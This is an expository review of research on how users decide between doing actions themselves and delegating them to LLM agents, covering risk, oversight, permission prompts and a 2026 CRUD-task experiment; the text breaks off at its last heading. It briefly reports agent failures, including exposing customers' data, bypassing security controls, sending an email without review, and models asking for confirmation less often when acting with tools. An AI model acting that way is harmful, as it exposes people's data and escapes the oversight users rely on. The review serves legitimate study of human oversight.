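# How users decide what to delegate to LLM agents: personal differences, task risk and human oversight

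## The choice between doing an action and delegating it

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that can act in software by calling functions, as well as write text. Software companies have begun to add such agents to applications that already have buttons and forms. In these hybrid interfaces, users repeatedly choose between doing an action by hand and asking an agent to do it. Their choice may depend on how much harm the action could do, or some people may delegate a lot and others very little, whatever the action. Which explanation is right matters for human oversight, because people may not check what an agent has done.

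Deleting a user account is a useful example because a mistake is hard to repair. Okta sells software that companies use to manage their employees' accounts, and its *Deactivate and delete user accounts* explains how to delete one manually. The administrator selects the account, clicks a button to deactivate it and confirms in a dialog box. She then finds the account again, clicks the username, clicks "Delete", and clicks "Delete" again in a second dialog. This takes six clicks, not counting menus and searching. She can reactivate a deactivated account, although she may have to reassign some of its applications, but she cannot restore it once it is deleted. Deletion also removes the user from every group and frees the username for someone else.

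The other route is a typed request. Okta's *User management*, the documentation of a tool for AI assistants, gives an example in which a new manager named Bob Martin is joining and an old test account with the same name still exists. The administrator asks the assistant to create the manager's account, put an employee named Alice Johnson under him in Sales, and then deactivate and permanently delete the test account. One message therefore combines a creation, an update and an irreversible deletion. The two Bob Martin accounts have similar addresses, and a mix-up would delete the new manager's account instead.

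### How a typed request becomes an action

A language model only produces output, so other software has to carry out any action, such as a deletion. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes the usual sequence. An application's developer first describes each function the model may use, giving its name, its purpose and the arguments (pieces of information) it needs. When a user types a request, the application sends it to the model with these descriptions. The model returns either ordinary text or a structured reply that names a function and fills in its arguments. The application then runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which writes an answer for the user. This cycle can repeat, so one request may lead to several function calls.

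In one of Google's examples, the user asks for the lights to go down to "a romantic level", and the model returns a call to a lighting function with a warm color and a brightness of 25 out of 100, though the user never gave a number. Filling gaps like this is much of what makes an agent convenient, but it can also introduce mistakes that produce no error message. A wrong guess hardly matters with a lamp. In the deletion example, the argument is an account identifier, and the function would run without error even if the model picked the wrong Bob Martin.

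The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems such as a company's user directory. With Okta's open-source MCP server, an administrator's command goes from the chat program to the server, which signs in to the directory with credentials set up beforehand. The server checks permissions at sign-in and again just before it calls the directory. The directory's technical response then goes to the model, which turns it into a plain-language reply. The permission checks establish that the server may delete users, but they don't assess whether a particular user should be deleted.

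Doing an action and delegating it can rely on almost all the same software. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a website-management system for an experiment on the choice between the two. Its forms and chat assistant act on the same data through the same programming interface, so deleting a record has the same effect either way. The difference is whether the user or the assistant picks the function and fills in the arguments.

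Not everyone would call such an assistant an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, even among the large AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process and use of tools. An assistant that makes one call at an administrator's request fits OpenAI's definition better than Anthropic's. For the choice between doing and delegating, what matters is that the software makes the change instead of the person.

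### Delegation, reliance and approval

In the narrow sense, delegation is handing the execution of an action to the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it more broadly, including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and some means of establishing trust. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) treats delegation as a mixture of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. This mixture helps to show how much an administrator hands over to an assistant. If she names a test account and asks the assistant to delete it, she hands over the execution and keeps the decision. If she asks it to clear out any old test accounts, the assistant also chooses which accounts to delete. Both requests are delegation in the narrow sense, but the second leaves far more for somebody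 to check.

Reliance, unlike delegation, means accepting an AI's answer or advice while still deciding or acting oneself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, a subjective attitude, from reliance, a behavior that researchers can observe when a person accepts or rejects a piece of advice. Much of the older research on trust in automation concerns systems that advise. Wheeler and colleagues call delegating a whole task "a different act from taking advice", since the system may also plan and carry out the actions. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), the user of an agent that acts has to consider both whether the output is correct and whether the agent should have taken the action at all.

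Published research does not always keep to this distinction. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use "delegation" for choosing to accept an AI's output rather than act independently, in tasks such as grammar checking and travel planning. They separate this from consultation, in which a person collects ideas from the AI but keeps full control of the decision. They argue, reasonably, that someone who accepts an answer without revising it gives up some authority over it. But a person can read a suggested sentence before accepting it, and accepting it does not cause an agent to change a company's records. In the terms used above, their experiment is about reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a range from asking for advice, to having the AI draft something, to having it act on the user's behalf, with the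 user keeping different degrees of control.

Users usually approve an agent's action through a permission prompt, which asks them to allow one action before it runs. Whether a prompt appears depends on the product and its settings, so an administrator who delegates a deletion may or may not be asked to approve it. Okta (2026) added explicit confirmation for destructive actions, such as deactivating users, to its open-source server in March 2026. Anthropic's *WordPress* describes a connection between the assistant Claude and the website service WordPress.com that lets users choose between an agent that asks before every change and one that goes ahead on its own. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends confirmation prompts but does not prescribe how users should interact with the agent.

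The three acts are easy to tell apart in the user directory example. If the administrator asks the assistant which of the two Bob Martin accounts is the test account, believes the answer and deletes that account by hand, she has relied on the AI but delegated nothing, except perhaps the lookup. If a colleague who already knows which account it is asks the assistant to delete it, he has delegated the deletion without taking any advice. When a confirmation prompt then shows the account's name, he may read it or click through without reading.

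Researchers who counted accepted answers would record the first administrator as a willing user of AI and miss that she keeps deletions for herself. Counting typed deletions would identify her colleague but would not show whether he reads prompts. Permission prompts appear only for actions that somebody has already chosen to delegate, so even a very high approval rate does not show how many deletions people chose to do by hand.

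### Two predictions about who delegates what

The four basic operations software performs on a record are create, read, update and delete, which programmers call CRUD. They make a convenient test because they differ in how much damage they can do. Reading an account changes nothing, whereas deleting the wrong one may be permanent. Dizon and colleagues treat reading and creating as fairly low-risk, and updating and deleting as riskier.

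Risk-calibrated delegation means delegating less as the possible harm of the action grows. If people delegate this way, the same administrator should hand over more of her reading than of her deleting. Dizon and colleagues took this expectation from the theory of trust in automation. If the agent misreads a request to list accounts, the administrator can ask again, but asking again does not undo a mistaken deletion.

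The expectation that people delegate less when an action is riskier assumes that they think the agent is more likely than they are to make a mistake. An administrator who thinks she is more error-prone than the agent might be more willing to delegate deletions because they are dangerous.

The personal-tendency account predicts that delegation rates differ a lot between people but little within each person. Some administrators would give the agent most of their work and others almost none, and each would delegate at a similar rate for reads and deletions. The invented figures below show the two patterns for two administrators, Ana and Ben.

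| Prediction | Administrator | Share of reads delegated | Share of deletions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-calibrated delegation | Ana | 90% | 20% |
| Risk-calibrated delegation | Ben | 60% | 10% |
| Personal tendency | Ana | 90% | 90% |
| Personal tendency | Ben | 10% | 10% |

Real behavior could well fall somewhere in between. Ana might drop from 90% to 60% and Ben from 30% to 5%, in which case both accounts are partly right and researchers need to measure how large each effect is. To do that, they need to observe the same people across several kinds of action, because group averages can mislead. If some users delegate fewer deletions while others, wary of their own mistakes, delegate more, the average may barely move even though nearly everyone is reacting to risk. It is also hard to identify separate choices in a bundled request. The message about Bob Martin contains a creation,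 an update and a deletion, and the administrator may have chosen to delegate each one or may just have kept adding to the same message.

The personal-tendency account describes a pattern without explaining its cause. People might differ because of habit, typing speed, earlier bad experiences or a liking for chat. Dizon and colleagues favor the hypothesis that the cause is dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust machines before meeting a particular one. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) separates momentary trust, which is a person's trust in the system on one particular task, from each participant's overall level of trust. Calibrated trust means trusting the system when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong, so it depends on the system's performance as well as the person's attitude.

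### Why the answer matters for oversight

When the administrator deletes the test account herself, she has to find it in a list, open it and go through two dialogs. Even if she does this carelessly, she has the account in front of her. If she types a request to an agent instead, she loses most of these chances to notice a mistake. The deletion then has human oversight only if somebody checks it before, during or after the run.

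Checking beforehand mostly means a permission prompt. To help applications decide which actions need one, the Model Context Protocol lets developers label functions as read-only or destructive. The protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that these labels are only hints and that a function without a label counts as potentially destructive by default. Prompts also depend on users reading them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action, and Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged approver will rubber-stamp requests. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. On that view, the administrator could be an approver in one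 product and an observer in another that uses the same assistant.

Checking during execution suits long jobs, where a person can watch the agent work and step in. A single deletion happens too quickly for that, but the user may be able to check a log or the changed page afterwards. The system built by Dizon and colleagues opens the relevant page after the assistant succeeds, so the user can see the result. Okta's sample workflow re-reads each affected account after a change, which is sensible but does not mean that a person has checked it.

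Checking an agent's work after it acts is much more useful when the action is reversible. The Next Web (2026) reported that when an agent deletes a post on WordPress.com, the post stays recoverable in the trash for 30 days. Categories and tags have no trash, so deleting them triggers an additional warning. For the Okta account, a later check can reveal the mistake but cannot undo it.

The two predictions imply quite different workloads for these checks. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 50 accounts to delete. With the risk-calibrated figures in the table, Ana delegates ten deletions and Ben five, and they do the other 85 themselves. With the personal-tendency figures, they delegate 50, of which 45 are Ana's. Whether anyone looks at those 45 before the accounts are deleted depends on what the software shows Ana and whether she reads it.

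## The 2026 experiment comparing task risk with differences between users

Dizon and colleagues gave 73 undergraduates tasks that differed in risk, and wrote up the experiment for a November 2026 conference in Osaka on human-agent interaction. Some participants used the AI assistant far more than others, but the type of operation made no statistically significant difference to their use of it. The differences between people are clear in the data, but the result on risk is much less certain because participants had little reason to fear a mistake and the researchers measured delegation only indirectly.

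### The participants, the website and the assistant

The participants worked in a content management system, software for running a website, which contained posts, user accounts and roles (sets of permissions an account can have). The 23 people in the Traditional-Only group had only the website's pages and forms. The 25 in the Hybrid group had these plus a chat assistant, with no instruction about which to use. The 25 in the AI-First group also had both, but the researchers told them to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The paper's introduction wrongly describes AI-First as chat-only. According to the method section, these participants could still use the pages when they needed to.

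People joined the groups in rotation as they registered, the first going to Hybrid, the second to AI-First, the third to Traditional-Only and so on. Of the 78 who registered, five did not start or did not finish, three of them in Traditional-Only. Rotation is not random assignment, and Dizon and colleagues say they cannot rule out selection effects. This is probably a minor problem, since students would have found it hard to get into a particular group on purpose. All participants reported English as their native language.

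All participants did the same 16 tasks in the same order, and each task involved one of the four CRUD operations. The numbers in brackets give each task's place in the sequence.

| Operation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Read | Review posts by language (2), view roles (8), inspect a role's permissions (9), view users (11), count users by nationality (14), check the new user's details (16) |
| Create | Write a post (3), write another post (6), create a role (10), create a user and assign a role (15) |
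| Update | Change profile information (1), edit a post (5), find and change a user (12) |
| Delete | Find and delete a post (4), delete another post (7), find and delete a user (13) |

A task ended when the website's pages or the assistant made the correct call to the underlying data, or when the participant clicked a button to give up. The next task began automatically. The system logged the time each task took, along with clicks, scrolls and page navigations. For the two groups that had the assistant, it also logged the number of chat turns per task.

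The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Dizon and colleagues chose for its speed, cost and intelligence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes it as a cheap, fast model for high-volume work such as translation and classification. More capable models were available by the time of the conference, and people might delegate more, or differently, to them. Dizon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the model, but they do not report how often the assistant misunderstood a request or changed the wrong record.

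The researchers told participants in both groups with an assistant that it could complete the tasks. They did not say that its output would always be correct or ask anyone to check it, although the website opened the relevant page after each successful action. This assurance may well have weakened any response to risk, because that response depends on some doubt about the agent.

### Chat turns by operation and by person

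Dizon and colleagues measured how much people relied on the assistant by counting chat turns. The average was 0.391 turns for read tasks, 0.386 for delete tasks, 0.354 for create tasks and 0.250 for update tasks. The researchers tested these differences with a Poisson mixed model, a statistical model for counts that allows each participant a different baseline. The differences were not significant at the usual 5% threshold (χ²(3) = 6.60, p = .086). If the operation made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear in about 9% of such experiments.

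Deletions drew about as many turns as reads, the safest operation, and about 1.5 times as many as updates. This doesn't fit risk-calibrated delegation, which predicts the fewest turns for deletions. Updates do fit the prediction, since they are riskier than reading or creating and drew the fewest turns.

An average of 0.250 turns per update task means that at most a quarter of those tasks involved any chat. By the same reasoning, at most 39% of reads and deletions did. Participants therefore did most of the tasks by hand, even though half of those with an assistant were told to use it as much as possible.

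Differences between people were much clearer than differences between operations. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in repeated measurements that lies between people, was .50. It stayed at .50 after the researchers accounted for whether a participant was in Hybrid or AI-First, so the instruction to use the assistant does not explain why some people used it so much more than others. A chart of every participant's turns on every task shows that some people in the AI-First group chatted on many tasks and others rarely or never did. Dizon and colleagues write that delegation varied far more between participants than between tasks, but they give no figure for the variance between tasks to compare with the .50.

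According to Dizon and colleagues, the instruction raised average use of the assistant only modestly above the level in the Hybrid group. They take this as a sign that people have a fairly stable tendency, which an instruction can shift slightly but not override. That is plausible, but they report neither the two averages nor a test of the difference, and the click counts give some reason to doubt that the effect was so small.

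### Clicks, scrolling and time

The assistant saved participants some effort but no measurable time. The table gives averages per task.

| Measure | Traditional-Only | Hybrid | AI-First | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page navigations | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 | AI-First lower than both other groups |
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 | All three groups differ |
| Scrolls | 10.50 | 7.87 | 8.44 | Hybrid lower than Traditional-Only |
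| Time in seconds | 48.20 | 51.90 | 46.60 | None (p = .772) |

The time includes writing a request, waiting for the reply and looking at the result. The fall in page navigations is probably larger than it looks, because the logs also counted each page the website opened after the assistant had acted.

Dizon and colleagues' written summary of these results does not match their numbers. They state in their discussion that Hybrid fell between the other two groups on every measure, but it had the fewest scrolls. They also write that scrolling did not change across the groups, although their overall test found a significant difference (p = .019). They conclude that Hybrid was not reliably distinguishable from either of the other groups, but it differed significantly from both on clicks. These discrepancies do not affect the results on delegation, but the paper's results section is the more reliable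 source for figures on hybrid interfaces.

The click counts are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the instruction had little effect. Compared with Traditional-Only, participants made 19% fewer clicks in Hybrid and 43% fewer in AI-First. Dizon and colleagues explain that a single request can replace all the clicks needed to find, open and change a record. But this applies equally to both groups, so it does not explain why AI-First saved more than twice as many clicks as Hybrid if its members chatted only a little more. Perhaps AI-First participants handed over whole tasks in single messages, while Hybrid participants used more of their messages for questions and corrections. If so, the instruction changed delegation a good deal more than one would infer from the number of chat turns.

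### Why a chat turn is not a delegated action

The number of chat turns can differ from the number of actions a participant delegates. A participant who asks the assistant which posts are in English and then finishes the task on the page has used a turn without delegating any change. Retrying a failed request takes two turns for one action. A participant can also ask for several actions in one turn, and the analysis would assign that turn to whichever task was open at the time. Dizon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the count as a proxy for reliance on the assistant, "not as a direct measure of trust or delegation quality".

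This matters most if some operations take more turns than others. Google's guide for developers recommends checking with the user before running a function with significant consequences, and instructing the model to ask clarifying questions when it needs to. With an assistant set up this way, a user would send two messages to delete something, the request and then a "yes". Dizon and colleagues do not say whether their assistant asked for confirmation.

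This could distort the comparison. For example, if participants had delegated 25% of the update tasks with one message each and 19.3% of the delete tasks with two messages each, the averages would match the published 0.250 turns for updates and 0.386 for deletions. Yet participants would have delegated a smaller share of deletions than updates, as risk-calibrated delegation predicts.

It is hard to guess from other models whether this happened. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in matched pairs, such as moving a generated thumbnail to the trash or deleting it permanently. When the models only had to judge a proposed action, they chose to go ahead without checking less often if it was irreversible. The drop ranged from 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. This suggests that deletions might well involve extra turns. But every model stopped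 to ask less often when it had to carry out the task with tools, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The Flash-Lite model tested was also a later one than the model in the website experiment.

A better measure was possible. The system ended each task when it detected the correct call, which came from either the website's pages or the assistant, and Dizon and colleagues write that in the Hybrid condition "we can identify when delegation actually occurs". Comparing the share of deletions that the assistant completed with the same share for updates would come close to answering the question directly, but they do not report this comparison. Reads would be harder to classify, because opening a page also fetches records, but creations, updates and deletions should be fairly clear. If the logs still exist, this analysis would need no new participants.

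### Three deletions in a fixed order

The average for deletions comes from only three tasks, two involving posts and one involving a user account. Deleting an account may feel more serious than deleting a post. If participants used the assistant freely for the posts but avoided it for the account, the average could hide the difference. The chart shows the individual tasks, but Dizon and colleagues report no averages or tests for them.

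Averages of this kind can hide large effects in individual items. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalyzed a study in which students chose partners from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. On average, pose made almost no difference to how often students chose Black partners (23% against 22%), and the original paper concluded that it had no influence. Yet about half of the photographs showed a significant effect. Students chose one man 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and 13% when it was expansive. Simonsohn thinks five to ten items are often enough if researchers choose them well and look at the results for each.

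The fixed order creates a separate problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a methods paper about brain imaging, warns that showing everyone the same items in the same order mixes the effects of the items with those of their position. This applies here because the four operations were not spread evenly across the session.

| Operation | Average position among the 16 tasks | Average chat turns per task |
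|---|---|---|
| Update | 6.0 | 0.250 |
| Delete | 8.0 | 0.386 |
| Create | 8.5 | 0.354 |
| Read | 10.0 | 0.391 |

Updates came earliest on average and had the fewest turns, while reads came latest and had the most. If participants grew more comfortable with the assistant during the session, that would produce much of this pattern regardless of risk. The first task was an update, which participants faced before they had seen the assistant do anything.

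Practice might also have made participants chat less as they got to know the website, which would have lowered the average for the read tasks because they came late. In *Conversational versus graphical user interfaces*, Liu, Rietz and Maedche (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that graphical interfaces have advantages over conversational ones when tasks are repeated. Dizon and colleagues acknowledge that practice and fatigue are confounded with task position. Including position in their model would have helped somewhat, but only a study that varies the order can properly separate the effects of position from those of task type.

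The operations also differed in how tedious they were. Counting users by nationality is tedious by hand but easy to ask the assistant to do. Changing a profile requires typing the new details either way, so the assistant saves less work. Risk may therefore explain little of the low figure for updates.

### Nothing to lose

Participants had no personal stake in the posts and accounts they deleted. The researchers had built the website for the experiment, so a mistaken deletion would not have removed anyone's work or locked out a colleague. An administrator at a real company could lose much more, especially when two accounts have the same name. The instructions also told participants to delete something, so they decided only how to do it.

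These students may therefore not have felt that deletion was risky, even though it generally is in software. A student who expected no harm from a wrong deletion had no reason to treat deleting differently from reading, so delegating both at the same rate may have been a sensible response to a risk close to zero.

Still, people can react to risk in an artificial setting. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used an agent on a computer with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated it on scales from 1 to 5 after each task. Trust was lowest for sending an email to a professor, with an average of 3.10, and the wish for the agent to ask first was strongest, at 4.65. Because the students had to use the agent for every task, their ratings do not show what they would have chosen to delegate. But the ratings make it harder to attribute the website experiment's result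 entirely to the lack of real consequences.

### A non-significant result and an untested explanation

Even with an ideal measure and ideal tasks, p = .086 would not show that risk has no effect. A non-significant result means the data are reasonably consistent with no effect, but they may be just as consistent with a moderate one.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in comparing deletions with reads. The 50 participants each had three delete tasks and six read tasks, for a total of 150 deletions and 300 reads. If the published averages are simple means, participants used about 58 chat turns on deletions and 117 on reads. With so few turns, a standard 95% interval runs from about 28% fewer chat turns per deletion than per read to about 35% more. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because chat turns tend to come in bursts. The data are therefore compatible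 with either a substantial reluctance to delegate deletions or a preference for delegating them.

The test was also not very well suited to detecting risk-calibrated delegation. It checked for any difference among the four operations, whereas risk-calibrated delegation predicts specifically that updates and deletions will draw fewer turns than reads and creations. Together, updates and deletions did draw about 15% fewer turns per task. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance, but it is in the predicted direction.

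Only the 25 people in Hybrid were free to choose without any instruction, and the analysis combined them with the 25 in AI-First. The AI-First participants had just agreed to use the assistant as much as possible, so they were less free to avoid using it for deletions. Dizon and colleagues do not report results by operation for Hybrid alone, although its conditions were the closest to ordinary use of a hybrid interface.

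Researchers often misread "not significant" as "no effect". Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles make this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly say the study may have missed a real effect.

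Dizon and colleagues end their abstract by suggesting that "delegation reflects who the user is more than what the task demands", and their advice to designers assumes that participants did not hold back on destructive operations. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they write that the result on operations should be read as inconclusive, not as evidence against risk-calibrated delegation. Their reason is that a count of turns cannot separate careful from casual use. People may respond to risk by giving the assistant more precise instructions or by checking its work, while using it just as often. To find out, Dizon and colleagues suggest analyzing messages for signs of hesitation, conditions and requests for verification, or asking participants to think aloud.

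The researchers suspect that people differed because of dispositional trust, which earlier studies linked to heavier use of automation. They leave this as a hypothesis because they collected no questionnaires and so cannot separate trust from other causes. They say that testing it would require a trust questionnaire before people first see the assistant.

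## What makes a task risky, and whether people respond to it

Dizon and colleagues treated updates and deletions as the riskier operations, but this ranking covers only one meaning of risk. A task may be risky because it is hard to undo, because a mistake would have serious consequences, or because the agent is likely to make one. Users may also feel that a task is risky whether or not it is. They could respond to one of these kinds of risk and ignore another.

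### Four kinds of risk

Reversibility depends mostly on the software, since one product deletes a record permanently and another keeps it in the trash for a month. The size of the loss depends on what the record contains and who needs it. The chance of a mistake depends on the agent and the request, and is higher, for example, when the directory lists two people named Bob Martin. Perceived risk, which is how risky a person judges a task to be, also depends on how nervous or confident that person is. A nervous user may see danger even in an edit that she could easily reverse.

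Deleting a dummy account that an administrator made an hour ago is irreversible but harmless. Reading a patient's medical file doesn't change the file, but the agent has to pass the contents to a language model, which may run on another company's servers. If the contents leak, nobody can undo it. The judgments in this table are only illustrative.

| Action given to an agent | Operation | Can the user undo it? | Possible loss | Chance of a mistake |
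|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a dummy account with a unique name | Delete | No | Almost none | Low |
| Delete one of two accounts with the same name | Delete | No | A colleague's access and settings | Higher |
| Summarize a patient's medical file | Read | Not if the contents leak | The patient's privacy | Low, but a leak is hard to notice |
| Raise every price in an online shop by 5% | Update | Yes, if the shop keeps the old prices | Large until somebody notices | Moderate |

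Experienced users see a risk in letting agents read data. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure and had 73 regular users of agents each rate five descriptions of these failures. Exposing information averaged 4.14 out of 5 for severity and was one of only two failures rated significantly more severe than the rest. The other was bypassing a security control. In one of the Reddit posts, an agent had answered a question with real customers' names and reservation times, which would count as a safe read if risk were ranked by type of operation.

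Tomašev and colleagues list the severity of failure, the difficulty of checking the result and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task. How hard the result is to check may explain an odd finding in *Assistant or Actor?*, the study of students using an agent. Finding the right version of an assignment to hand in was the one task of five that the researchers rated as high-stakes. Yet the students trusted the agent about as much on this task as on the easy ones (3.80 out of 5), and their wish for it to ask first was the weakest of all (2.40). *Assistant or Actor?* concludes that high stakes alone do not make people more cautious, and suggests that people become so when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, like the email to a professor.

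The paper's task list also labels the assignment check as irreversible. But the agent only named a file, which the students could open and check before taking the irreversible step of submitting it themselves.

The email task also differed from the others in ways that have little to do with risk. The agent sent the message without showing it to the student first, and students rated its work least successful on this task (3.70, against 4.30 or more on the others). They may have been reacting to an unpleasant surprise or a mediocre email as much as to being unable to unsend it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause, and propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while keeping the stakes constant.

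### What people say they would delegate

The claim that trust matters more than risk goes back to *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019). Lubars and Tan proposed that people's willingness to delegate a task depends on their motivation to do it, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. To test this, they surveyed people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk about 100 tasks, ranging from diagnosing cancer to breaking up with a partner. Half of the respondents imagined doing the task themselves (the personal survey) and half imagined asking someone else to do it (the expert survey).

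In Lubars and Tan's survey, each respondent rated statements about one task and chose among four arrangements: the person works alone, the person leads with the AI's help, the AI leads with the person's help, or the AI works alone. Lubars and Tan kept 992 of 1,000 responses. Most people wanted AI involved but preferred a person to lead, and none of the 100 tasks had an average preference for full automation.

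The table shows how strongly some of the ratings correlated with the amount of AI control people wanted. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| What respondents rated | Factor | Personal survey | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task reliably | Trust | .520 | .593 |
| The AI's alignment with their interests and values | Trust | .481 | .522 |
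| Need for social skills | Difficulty | −.303 | −.294 |
| Need for creativity | Difficulty | −.223 | −.290 |
| Chance that an unpredictable situation causes failure | Risk | Not significant | −.135* |
| Need to hold someone accountable for failure | Risk | Not significant | −.123* |
| Harm caused by failure | Risk | Not significant | −.106* |

*Significant only before Lubars and Tan corrected for running 25 tests.

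None of the three risk ratings met the corrected significance threshold. In the expert survey, trust in the AI's ability accounted for about 35% of the variance in preferences, and the harm from failure accounted for about 1%.

However, some of this contrast comes from how Lubars and Tan labeled the statements. Their main statement about trust was "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task", which is largely a judgment of how likely the agent is to make a mistake, and that is a kind of risk under the fourfold division above. Their survey therefore suggests that people do consider risk, but care much more about the chance of error than about the size of the loss. Biswas and colleagues also found that people who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy were more likely to accept its output. In both studies, the same people judged the AI and made the choice, so a generally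 favorable view of AI could have raised both their rating of it and their willingness to use it.

Greater harm may also lower trust. In the expert survey, people wanted less AI involvement in explaining a diagnosis and treatment options to a cancer patient than to a flu patient (1.4 against 2.2, on a scale from 1, where the person works alone, to 4, where the AI does). They also had less faith in the AI's ability to explain these things to the cancer patient (2.4 against 3.8 out of 5). Only five people rated each task, so these figures are rough, but they show how an effect of harm could be mistaken for an effect of trust.

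Lubars and Tan found that respondents agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was .063 in the personal survey and .174 in the expert survey. Knowing the task therefore helps very little in predicting how much control a particular person will want AI to have.

Disagreement among respondents in Lubars and Tan's survey does not support the personal-tendency account, because each person rated only one task. Cleaning the house, for example, was among the most contentious tasks, but someone who would leave it entirely to an AI may like AI in general or may just hate cleaning. Lubars and Tan acknowledge that they could not determine whether individuals were consistently for or against AI.

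Wheeler and colleagues avoided this problem by having each of 289 American adults rate nine scenarios, each from a different area of life. For each one, they asked how much of the task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, and scored the answer from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area of life | Average desired automation |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
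| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Everyone rated all nine areas, so these differences cannot come from different kinds of people rating different areas. Stated preferences clearly depend on the task.

It is less clear that preferences for automation depend on risk. Mental health ranks last, as one would expect if people hold back when mistakes could do serious harm. But creative work ranks just below physical health, although a bad illustration is much less dangerous than bad medical advice. Personal finance ranks in the middle, even though it tied with mental health for the greatest concern about privacy. Opinions about finance were also unusually divided. In about 19% of responses, people wanted no automation, and in 17% they wanted the AI to do everything. Both shares were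 among the three highest of the nine areas.

Wheeler and colleagues then tested all the ratings together to see which predicted desired automation. Each extra point of trust in the agent went with almost half a point more desired automation. The task's importance for the well-being of the respondent or people close to them made practically no difference, nor did concern about privacy. This looks much like the 2019 result, with a strong role for trust and a weak one for the size of the loss.

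The analysis could easily have missed an effect of stakes, though. It compared scenarios while holding trust constant, so if high stakes reduce trust and lower trust reduces delegation, that effect would appear as an effect of trust. It also held the area of life constant, so the large gap between travel and mental health could not count as evidence that stakes matter. Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted little or no automation for their reasons. One option was "the consequences of a mistake would be too serious", but the paper does not report how many people chose it.

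### Trust in flawed plans for riskier tasks

In surveys like these, people judge an agent they have never used. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) instead had 248 people work with one on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action, do both or do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often current agents fail. People's reactions to a plausible but faulty plan have probably changed less.

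The researchers chose the tasks with a pilot study, in which nine people rated the risk of relying on the assistant for each of ten tasks. Exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair ranked in the riskier half, while setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a week in Japan ranked in the safer half. Surprisingly, the repair appointment was rated riskier than international flights, although a mistake with the flights would probably cost more. This could be chance, since there were only nine raters, but perceived risk also need not match the size of the possible loss.

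All three high-risk tasks came with flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks with sound ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Higher risk and worse plans should both have made participants warier, yet trust barely changed. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones as often as the sound ones, about 87% of the time.

| Task | Risk group | Plan | Share who trusted the plan, in the two groups that could not edit it |
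|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | Flawed | 89% and 80% |
| Repay a credit card | High | Flawed | 79% and 89% |
| Book a television repair | High | Flawed | 90% and 97% |
| Set an alarm | Low | Sound | 94% and 97% |
| Book flights | Low | Sound | 87% and 84% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | Sound | 81% and 81% |

He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan with the top quality mark or distrusted one without it. The average score was .50, the same score a participant would have got by trusting every original plan, since half of those plans were flawed.

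This measure is somewhat unfair to the participants. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it produced the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so the people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The plan for Japan got the top mark, but only 6% of fully automatic runs succeeded because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. The currency plan is a better example of misplaced trust, because it combined two transactions into one step and the agent always missed one unless somebody edited the plan.

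Editing plans or supervising their execution did not help people judge the agent better. Participants who could edit plans were no better calibrated overall, and they were significantly worse on the alarm task, partly because some of them spoiled a good plan. Participants who supervised the execution did no better than those who did not, and calibrated trust in the result was between .64 and .66 in all four groups. He and colleagues think the plans looked too convincing. One participant wrote that they "look nice" and saw no room for improvement.

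### Perceived risk differs between people

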